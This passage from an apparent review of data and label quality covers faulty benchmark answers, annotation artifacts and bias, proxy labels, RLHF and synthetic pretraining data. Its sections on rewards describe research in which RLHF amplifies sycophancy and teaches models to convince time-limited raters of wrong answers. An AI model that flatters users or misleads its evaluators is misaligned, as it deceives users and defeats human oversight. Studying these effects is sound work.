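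This filter favours questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and models can solve 80 percent of the sound ones. Then 190 sound questions pass the filter along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, and the faulty share rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent. Human reviewers would have to remove the faulty questions that pass. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The research company FutureHouse judged about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers to be wrong or misleading. The benchmark's makers ran their own checks and put the error rate at 18 percent.

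In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then audited the whole set using outside experts, repeated attempts by models, and a final decision by their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation that accompanied an answer, and "uncertain" often meant that the auditors lacked the necessary expertise, so the 73 percent of questions that were revised or left uncertain did not necessarily all have wrong official answers. The table gives the accuracy of four models, in percent, on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover questions where the auditors changed the problem or the answer.

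| Model | All, original | All, verified | Changed, original | Changed, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

For most models, the overall gain is about a quarter of the gain on the changed questions, which implies that the auditors changed the problem or answer in about a quarter of the text questions. As with ImageNet, the models' overall ranking stayed the same but their ranking on the changed questions shifted, with GPT-5.2 moving from third to first among these four.

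Some of the gain may be circular, because models helped find the faulty questions and propose repairs. The auditors' judgements are also open to dispute. One question was about a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say how often the second model accepts if the two are identical. The official answer was slightly less than always, because of small rounding differences in the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory, but the original answer describes what a real machine might do.

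Zhai and colleagues published the 689 uncertain questions with a note on the expertise needed to settle each one. According to The Decoder, FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of the chemistry and biology questions.

Audits that use models to flag possible errors tend to miss errors that the models share. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked the official answer to a multiple-choice statistics question only if at most one model had agreed with it. The audit found two wrong answers in a 28-question high-school exam, but it would have missed any wrong answer that two or more models also gave.

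### Clues in correctly labelled data

A dataset can mislead a model even if every label is right. In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers gave crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

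The workers took shortcuts that often indicate the label: across the dataset, "not" or "nobody" is a frequent sign of a contradiction, and an added purpose is a frequent sign of a neutral hypothesis. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. For the contradiction, a worker wrote that she was not taking money for her sticks. For the neutral hypothesis, a worker added that she was selling them to help provide for her family.

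*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) tested how much these clues reveal by training a simple classifier that never saw the premise. It chose the right label for about 67 percent of SNLI and 53 percent of a similar dataset, MultiNLI. Guessing would be right about a third of the time on either one. A model given both sentences could also do well by relying on the clues, so a high score on these datasets is weak evidence that it can reason from one sentence to another. The result does not show that such a model does rely on them.

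The problem remains when language models replace the crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers that saw only the hypothesis also did well on data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models' writing probably shares some patterns.

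Developers can reduce a model's reliance on clues in the hypothesis by giving less weight to training examples that a hypothesis-only model already answers confidently. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that dropping this adjustment lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points. The SNLI test set contains the same clues, and using them improves a model's score, so this small difference does not establish how well the method works.

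### Dialect and toxicity

Many websites detect abusive comments with models trained on people's judgements of what is offensive. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that annotators of widely used datasets had labelled tweets as toxic more often when the tweets contained features of African American English. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if an African American had written it.

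The two groups of tweets might differ in content, so such a correlation does not prove that the labels are wrong. Sap and colleagues therefore also asked annotators to judge tweets in African American English after telling some of them about the dialect. Those annotators were significantly less likely to call the tweets offensive. Because the content was the same, the difference must come from what the annotators knew or assumed about the writer. The information may have made some of them too lenient, but the original labels still measured something besides the words of the tweet.

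Adding annotators from the same pool would not have fixed this. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for such tasks, are younger and more often white than the population. They cite research showing that combined labels match white annotators' judgements disproportionately often.

The wording of a task can shift labels too. In another experiment that Fleisig and colleagues describe, annotators were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. A model trained on the feature labels would find more violations than people do, even if every label described the outfit accurately.

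### Cost as a proxy for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The target was how much care each patient needed, but the algorithm predicted each patient's costs for the following year, because insurance records contain costs and sick patients usually cost more.

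The researchers compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, average costs were about $35,500 for Black patients and about $34,100 for white patients. An audit that only compared predictions with recorded costs would have found little wrong.

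Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, above which the program automatically identified patients for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse results on measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar. Hospitals spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap in health would raise the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

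Completely accurate cost records would have given the same result, because the error was in the choice of proxy. Finding it required a second measure closer to the target. That measure was also imperfect, because doctors can record only the conditions they diagnose, and patients who see doctors less often may have more undiagnosed illness. If so, the true gap would be wider.

### Whether disagreement is error

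Most audits use the agreement of other people as the standard for deciding that a label is wrong. Whether this is reasonable depends on why people disagree.

On the traditional view, disagreement among annotators is noise around a correct answer. Some annotators are careless or answer at random to earn money faster, and keeping every label would preserve their mistakes. Combining many judgements can also be very accurate. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* describes a contest in which hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. A guess of 800 pounds would have been an error rather than a valuable minority perspective. Similarly, one official answer in MMLU's Formal Logic questions is wrong whatever anyone's background, because it counts one formula as correct and another as incorrect when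 they differ only by a pair of unnecessary brackets.

Kucharski discusses GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with emotions. Five annotators tagged a comment whose writer was pleased about something they had been waiting for since September. The dataset kept any emotion that at least two annotators had chosen, which left only "approval", chosen by two of the five. A model trained on these combined labels predicted them better than 87 percent of the annotators did. Kucharski concludes that such a model has at best learned the rule for combining labels, which is a much smaller achievement than understanding emotions better than people do.

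*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, argues that methods which treat annotators as noisy sensors mistake cultural differences for random error. In one of its examples, students and members of the local community labelled tweets by vulnerable people in Chicago, and the community members called more of the tweets aggressive. Munir and colleagues say that the students underestimated aggression, and they attribute the difference to the community members' wish to protect their neighbourhoods. A majority vote among students would have been consistent but would have excluded the people who knew the setting best. However, a wish to protect people could also lead someone to flag harmless posts, so the example is stronger evidence that the groups used different standards than that either standard was right.

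Working conditions may also explain some of the agreement between annotators. Munir and colleagues cite annotators who say they can lose their pay for departing from the instructions. That gives them a reason to guess what the client wants, so their agreement is weak evidence about the target.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, apply the argument even to physical measurements. One team's model classified Martian terrain into 14 types with 74 percent accuracy, which rose to 92 percent when the team merged the types into five. Neither set of labels is the true one, and which is better depends on what the people choosing a landing site need to know. The creators of a popular mushroom dataset labelled species of unknown edibility as poisonous and kept no record of which ones. Later researchers have treated those labels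 as facts.

These examples show that people always choose what to record and how, but a label can still be wrong. A mushroom either poisons people or does not, and the complaint about that dataset is convincing because "poisonous" may be false for some of the species. The case against a single correct label is much stronger for emotions or offensiveness, where the target partly consists of how people react, and developers have to decide whose reactions count.

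Developers who preserve disagreement between annotators still need a way to reject careless work. Fleisig and colleagues, who favour this approach, concede that it will see limited use without one. They suggest including control questions on which no reasonable person could disagree. They also warn against assuming that demographic groups explain most differences between annotators. In one study of hate speech, annotators' race helped to predict their labels, but their gender and education did not. Their use of social media and their opinions about online abuse helped a great deal.

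### From wrong labels to a wrong model

The number of wrong labels in a dataset does not show whether better labels would have changed the trained model, partly because the effect depends on how the errors are distributed. Errors in MMLU or HLE also do not show how many errors the training data contain, unless the test questions have leaked into that data.

In the ImageNet audit, NASNet agreed with wrong test labels more often than smaller networks did. Northcutt and colleagues offer several possible explanations. NASNet may have learned the same mistakes from its training labels. Its developers may have adjusted its design to score well on a test set that contained the mistakes. Or larger networks may be more sensitive to the change in the mix of labels that correction causes. Cleaner training labels would have solved the problem only in the first case, and an audit of finished models cannot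 distinguish between these three explanations.

Obermeyer and colleagues also tested how the choice of label affects a model, by training new models on the hospital's data with the same inputs but different prediction targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of those ranked as highest-risk when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

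## Experiments that change who labels the data

Obermeyer and colleagues kept the same patients and changed only what the labels recorded. Other experiments keep the same examples and change the annotators, their instructions or the task layout. Differences between the resulting models must then come from the labelling or from chance variation between training runs.

### One set of tweets, five versions of the task

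In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues paid 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task and collected three labels per tweet in every version. The versions used the same definitions and differed only in how the screens presented the questions. The table gives the percentage of positive labels.

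| Version of the task | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 |

The single screen produced the fewest positive labels. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. When annotators answered one question for all their tweets before starting on the other, they gave fewer positive labels to whichever question came second. They may have been tired. In *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*, Eckman, Kern and colleagues also suggest motivated misreporting, survey researchers' term for wrong answers given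 to finish a task faster.

The researchers then trained separate copies of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on each version's labels for 2,250 of the tweets. They tested every copy on the other 750 tweets, using the labels from all five versions together. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive and negative examples, ranged from 77.2 to 80.2 percent for offensive language and from 68.1 to 70.4 percent for hate speech. The single-screen labels produced the worst model for offensive language. Models did no better on labels from their own version of the task than on labels from the others. The correct answers were unknown, so a low score means only that a model agreed less with the annotators as a whole.

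The models' predictions differed less than the labels did. For hate speech, majority labels from different versions agreed at 0.48 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' predictions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84, probably because training averaged out much of the random error in three-person majorities. For offensive language, the single-screen model agreed with the other four at only 0.68 to 0.75, while those four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. Chance variation between training runs should affect all pairs about equally, so this gap is good evidence that screen layout affected what the model learned.

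### Models that learn an annotator's habits

Crowd workers who write examples leave traces of their own style. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which a few workers had written most of the text. One person had written 24 percent of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. When BERT received the writer's identity along with each question, its accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on MultiNLI. Accuracy on the third dataset, CommonsenseQA, rose by 1.7 points, which could have been chance. A worker's identity provides no scientific information, so the gain on OpenBookQA must come from regularities in how that worker wrote. BERT could also recognise many of the most prolific writers from their text alone, which means that a model can exploit such habits even without being given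 the writer's identity.

Geva and colleagues then tested models on examples from annotators who had contributed nothing to the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on examples from five groups of new annotators was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, and some new annotators' examples were easier than average.

To check whether new annotators had simply written harder questions, the researchers took a prolific annotator whose work they had kept out of training and moved 10 to 30 percent of that person's examples into the training set, keeping its size the same. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the rest of that person's examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which would be surprising if the questions were just hard. Accuracy hardly changed on MultiNLI, which has about 400,000 examples and relies less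 on a few writers. For the two smaller datasets, a random test set therefore overestimates how well a model has learned the task.

A model can legitimately use an annotator's identity to predict that person's own judgement. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had models learn a set of numbers to represent each annotator. On GoEmotions, this raised one model's accuracy in predicting individual annotators' labels from 63 to 70 percent, while adding an identification number to the text instead lowered it to 61 percent. The improvement may reflect real differences in how people read a comment, but it would also appear if some annotators overused one tag.

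### Feedback from different groups

Annotators also differ in what they value. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them about 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than in average ratings.

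The researchers fine-tuned seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o mini then scored the results. Models trained on women's feedback scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the gap between white and Black raters' feedback was almost as large.

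The differences between raters carried over to the models, but their meaning is less clear. Although GPT-4o mini agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, it scored every model against a single standard of emotional awareness. A model trained on feedback from Black or conservative raters may have scored lower because it learned a different idea of emotional awareness.

How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Compared with no fine-tuning, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging each answer's ratings by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and using a single rater's score by 0.146. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is a useful signal, but averaging removes that disagreement and did about as well as keeping every rating. A simpler explanation is that an average contains less random error than one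 person's rating and more detail than a majority vote. Using only unanimous ratings reduced toxicity by 0.039, perhaps because it left too little data, since raters disagreed on 85 percent of the answers.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on individual preferences. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries had rated language models' answers to their own prompts. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on these ratings. One learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned a separate representation of each rater. Two years after the ratings, 530 of these people talked to both copies, the original model, and a model that had received a written description of the person, without knowing which was which.

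Participants saw one answer from each model and chose the personalised copy in 31.8 percent of trials, the pooled copy in 28.5 percent, the original in 22.0 percent and the model with the written description in 17.7 percent. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled copy 4.3 points above the original and the personalised copy 5.8 points above it. Training on pooled ratings thus produced about three quarters of the personalised copy's improvement in ratings, which suggests that people have much in common in what they reward.

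### Rewards for agreement, length and confidence

Some of these common preferences are undesirable. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the fine-tuned copies wrote longer answers than the other models. GPT-5.4 also scored them higher on ten-point scales, by 0.5 points for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and by 0.6 points for seeking a personal relationship with the user.

Participants' own ratings favoured the same traits. With length and the other traits held constant, one extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.3 points higher out of 100. Participants also favoured useful qualities such as specific, tailored content, where an extra point went with a rating 4.9 points higher. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer went with 57 percent higher odds that a participant would choose it. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled copy's advantage.

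In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how people's bias toward answers that match the user's beliefs reaches a trained model. They cite an earlier analysis of preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people tended to prefer such answers even after controlling for truthfulness.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 60 percent of the time. The standard reward model, called Bradley–Terry, treats the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer as the difference between the two answers' rewards. It therefore learns to give agreement an extra reward of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another, ideal reinforcement learning gives

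odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(0.41β)

where β measures how strongly training pursues reward at the cost of moving away from the original model. A model that agreed 30 percent of the time would agree 39 percent of the time with β = 1 and 76 percent with β = 5. In the second case it has amplified the raters' bias, since they chose agreement only 60 percent of the time. But a model that initially agreed only 1 percent of the time would reach just 7 percent with β = 5. Training does much less harm where the model already knows the answer and rarely defers to the user.

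To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an unjustified challenge. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers received the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the rest. This confirms that optimising a reward can amplify its bias, though the bias may come partly from the reward models' inability to tell which answer is true, not only from human raters.

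Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief tends to reward an answer that repeats it. In *PRISM-X*, raters judged answers to their own prompts and sycophancy rose, which fits the conjecture. Testing it properly would require other people to rate the same answers. A similar mechanism may help explain the over-agreeable ChatGPT model that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

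Raters who lack the time to check an answer may reward one that merely sounds right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to difficult reading questions and programming problems. RLHF made a model better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on the reading questions and 18.3 percent on the programming problems. Comparing raters with one another may not reveal this problem, because raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026).

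### Language models as annotators

Many researchers now have language models label their data. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how this affects social science conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one human labels supported. The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. The models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones.

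Even accurate labels can lead to a false conclusion if the error rates differ between the groups being compared. Suppose 20 percent of the posts in each of two online communities are abusive. A model flags all of the abusive posts, but also 5 percent of the harmless posts in the first community and 1 percent in the second. Almost 98 percent of its labels are correct, but by those labels 24.0 percent of posts are abusive in the first community and 20.8 percent in the second. With 5,000 posts from each, this false difference is clearly statistically significant, and adding more machine labels would make it look more certain.

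Baumann and colleagues found that a model's accuracy accounted for 8 percent of the explained variation in this risk and the wording of prompts for less than 1 percent, while the type of task mattered more. Wrong conclusions were most common, at nearly 70 percent, when the result from human labels was close to the threshold for significance. In such cases, changing a few labels can change whether the result is significant, and using a second group of human annotators might do the same. The overall figure of 31 percent may therefore overstate how often model labels give a substantially different picture. Deliberate misuse is a more serious concern. By choosing among these models and a handful of prompts, a researcher could produce a significant result for 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect.

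Another worry is that models reproduce the views of majority groups. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared three models with human annotators on four tasks involving toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models agreed slightly more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but slightly more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity tasks. How much people disagreed about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than gender, race or education did. This is some evidence against a consistent bias towards one group, but broad categories such as "white" and "non-white" could hide larger differences within them.

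Asking a model to answer as a member of a group is an unreliable way to recover that group's views. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared 11 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns them into assistants. Before tuning, these prompts moved the models' ratings closer to the real ratings of every group. After tuning, they still did so for majority groups but moved ratings further from those of minority groups, mainly on offensiveness, where the models relied on stereotypes. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested such prompts on reward models and found almost no significant effect across 180 demographic groups.

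Further training does not reliably solve this. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), fine-tuning models for German culture improved their match with survey answers in 42.5 percent of comparisons across demographic groups and worsened it in 49.7 percent. The results for Mexican culture were similar.

Models can still predict what people prefer on average. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. It held its own conversations with the four models and ranked them in the same overall order as the real participants had. But it picked a given participant's favourite only 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 40 percent when it read the participant's actual conversations. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 69 percent of the time. A simulated panel may therefore help a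 developer choose between models, but it is a poor source of data about individuals.

### Judges that favour their own students

Developers often use the same model to write training data and to judge the model trained on that data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of this practice. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate student model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against one another.

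The table gives a *preference leakage score*, which measures how much more often students win when their own teacher is the judge. The score would be 20 percent if each student won 60 percent of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40 percent of those judged by the other student's teacher.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
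| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large for two pairs of teachers and almost absent for the third. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may favour similar answers, in which case replacing one with the other as judge would not remove the bias. Li and colleagues also found that the bias grew with the share of generated text in the training data and was strongest in the smallest students. They suggest that small models mainly pick up surface features such as format. A student can therefore score higher by inheriting its teacher's style, even if an unrelated judge would see no improvement.

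### Correcting machine labels with a small human sample

A few human labels can correct an average calculated from many machine labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the method:

corrected average = machine average on the large set − (machine average − human average on the small set)

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 100,000 comments people would find offensive. A language model labels 26 percent of them offensive. People then label another 500 comments, drawn at random from the same source, and mark 105 of them (21 percent) as offensive. The model labels 135 of the same 500 (27 percent) offensive, so it overestimates by 6 percentage points. Subtracting 6 from 26 gives a corrected estimate of 20 percent.

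The precision of the correction depends on how often the model and the people disagree about individual comments. Suppose 35 of the 500 comments are offensive only according to the model and 5 only according to the people. The three possible estimates are then:

| Labels used | Estimate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 machine labels | 26.0% | 25.7% to 26.3% |
| 500 human labels | 21.0% | 17.4% to 24.6% |
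| Both, with the correction | 20.0% | 17.6% to 22.4% |

The machine labels alone give a very narrow interval around the wrong number. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one based on 1,070 human labels. The correction changes the average but not the individual labels, so a classifier trained on the 100,000 machine labels would still learn to label too many comments as offensive.

The method makes no assumption about how accurate the model is, but in its basic form both sets of comments must be random samples from the same population. If people had labelled only comments from last year, or only those that were easy for the model, the 6-point correction might be wrong for the rest. The researcher also can't use a model that was trained on those 500 human labels, because its errors on them would look too small.

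Poor machine labels can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the method that multiplies the machine labels by an adjustable weight. Setting the weight to zero removes their influence, so with a well-chosen weight the method need not do worse than using only the human labels.

When Baumann and colleagues tried two related correction methods, false positives fell to the expected rate, but the share of real effects that the analysis missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. Part of the reason is probably that uncorrected machine labels give intervals that are too narrow, which makes it easier to declare an effect, whether or not it is real. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the false positive rate was about 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed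 human and machine labels without a correction.

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the hospital corrected a classifier using its radiologists' readings, the estimate would repeat the radiologists' underestimate of how many patients are ill. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes a second layer of correction. Ordinary annotators label a random sample, and an expert reviews a random part of it. The expert's decisions correct the annotators' labels, which then correct the machine's. In simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using the expert's labels alone, provided the annotators' labels contained useful information.

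Every item in the sample must have some chance of expert review. Many projects send an expert only the items that annotators disagree on, so mistakes that the annotators share go uncorrected. Even with proper sampling, the method estimates the labels the expert would have given to every item, so any systematic error in the expert's judgement remains.

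## Experiments with one round of synthetic training data

A model can write whole training documents as well as label them, and its errors can then affect all the text a student model is trained on. In the simplest experiments, which use one round of generation, the model writes a fixed set of documents and researchers train a student on them, without training another model on the student's output.

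### Rewrites and generated textbooks

Microsoft's Phi models drew attention to pretraining on generated text. Phi-1.5, from 2023, had 1.3 billion parameters (weights) and learned mostly from generated textbooks. According to *It's All Training*, Phi-1.5 matched the test scores of much larger models, but Microsoft added selected web pages back into the training data for later Phi models. Phi-4's developers argued that generated text improves reasoning but conceded that it can leave a model with weaker factual knowledge.

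*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compared natural and synthetic text by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text was unfiltered web pages. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote these pages in two styles, clear encyclopedic English and question-and-answer form. It also wrote new textbook chapters, taking only their topics from the web. The researchers measured each trained model's loss on 15 collections of English text that it had not trained on.

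| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rewrites only | No faster |
| One third rewrites, two thirds web pages | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web pages | Higher loss |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web pages | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search, the best share of encyclopedic rewrites in the training data was about 30 percent for every model size and data budget tested. The best share of textbooks was often below 5 percent for small models with little data. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were better training data than those by a 3-billion-parameter model. Rewrites by a 70-billion-parameter model were no better than the 8-billion model's, and its encyclopedic rewrites were consistently worse.

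It is not clear why mixtures work best. The generated text used a slightly narrower range of words than the web pages, which could explain why it did poorly alone. But the web pages, which had the widest vocabulary and the word frequencies closest to the test collections, did not produce the best models either. The pages were also unfiltered, so rewriting them may have given some of the benefit of good filtering.

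According to the paper, the textbook results partly support theories of model collapse, while the rewrite results are evidence against applying those theories generally. In most of those theories, any departure from natural text is an error. But the target here was a varied set of test collections, so a departure from raw web pages could bring a student closer to it. The experiments measured loss and did not check whether the students had learned false facts.

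### A formula for the best share of rewrites

Generating rewrites takes computing power that developers could spend on a larger student or more training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include this cost when they estimate the best share. They predict a student's loss as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

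where N is the number of parameters in the student, D the number of tokens it trains on, R the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and T the number of different natural tokens available. The researchers estimate the remaining constants from training runs.

A/N^α is the loss that comes from the student's limited size, and it shrinks as the student grows. B/D^β is the loss that comes from limited training, and it shrinks as D grows. E(R) is the loss that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited data:

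E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

This divides the test text into a portion λₙ that natural text covers better and a portion λₛ that rewrites cover better. ρₙ is the rewrites' coverage of the first portion as a fraction of natural text's coverage of it, and ρₛ is natural text's coverage of the second portion as a fraction of the rewrites' coverage of it. E₀ does not depend on the mixture.

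An invented example shows why a mixture of natural text and rewrites can give a lower loss than either alone. Suppose natural text is better for 80 percent of the test text, and rewrites give half as much coverage there. Rewrites are better for the other 20 percent, where natural text gives a tenth as much coverage. Using natural logarithms and leaving out E₀, the remaining loss is 0.46 with natural text alone and 0.55 with rewrites alone. It is lowest, at 0.33, when 31 percent of the text is rewrites. Up to that share, adding rewrites lowers the loss because they cover cases that natural text barely covers. Beyond it, the loss rises because they displace too much of the natural text needed for the other 80 percent.

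F is a penalty for repeating natural text:

F = P(1 − R)^s × [(1 − R)D/T − 1]

The fraction (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes the student makes through the natural text, so the bracket counts passes after the first, and the penalty is zero if there are none. P sets the size of the penalty, and (1 − R)^s reduces it when the student trains on rewrites between repetitions.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations and rewriting takes about 4MRD more, where M is the number of parameters in the rewriter. With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter and 32 percent rewrites, rewriting takes nearly twice as many operations as training for a student with 200 million parameters, but adds less than 2 percent for a student with 22 billion.

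Roberts and colleagues first assumed an unlimited supply of natural text. They used web pages already filtered for educational value. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, had rewritten these pages as mathematical explanations, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. The estimated best share of rewrites rose from under 10 percent at the smallest budget, 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, to 32 percent at the largest, 10²², because rewriting takes less compute relative to training as the budget grows. On general text, the best share should stay near 32 percent at larger budgets, since E(R) is lowest at about that share. For mathematics and code, the best share reached 100 percent.

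To check the forecast, they trained 22-billion-parameter models on data containing 0, 32, 50 and 100 percent rewrites. The model trained with 32 percent had the lowest loss on general text, and its loss was within 1.1 percent of the prediction. They didn't test 25 or 40 percent, which might have done as well.

The table compares two of these models with the rewriter in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using a model's predictions. Lower values are better.

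| Test text | Web pages only | 32 percent rewrites | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| C4 web pages | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| 4chan posts | 1.162 | 1.023 | 0.952 |
| Programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

The student with 32 percent rewrites took about a tenth as much computing power to train as its rewriter. It beat the rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources but was slightly worse on average, almost entirely because of its results on programming languages.

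The student did not necessarily learn to beat SmolLM2 from SmolLM2's rewrites. It was about thirteen times larger, and a student of the same size trained only on web pages already beat SmolLM2 on six sources. Comparing the two students shows the effect of the rewrites more clearly. Adding rewrites greatly improved the predictions of code, probably because SmolLM2 had trained on code collections that the educational web pages lacked and some of that knowledge reached the student through the rewrites.

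### Rewriting without a stronger model

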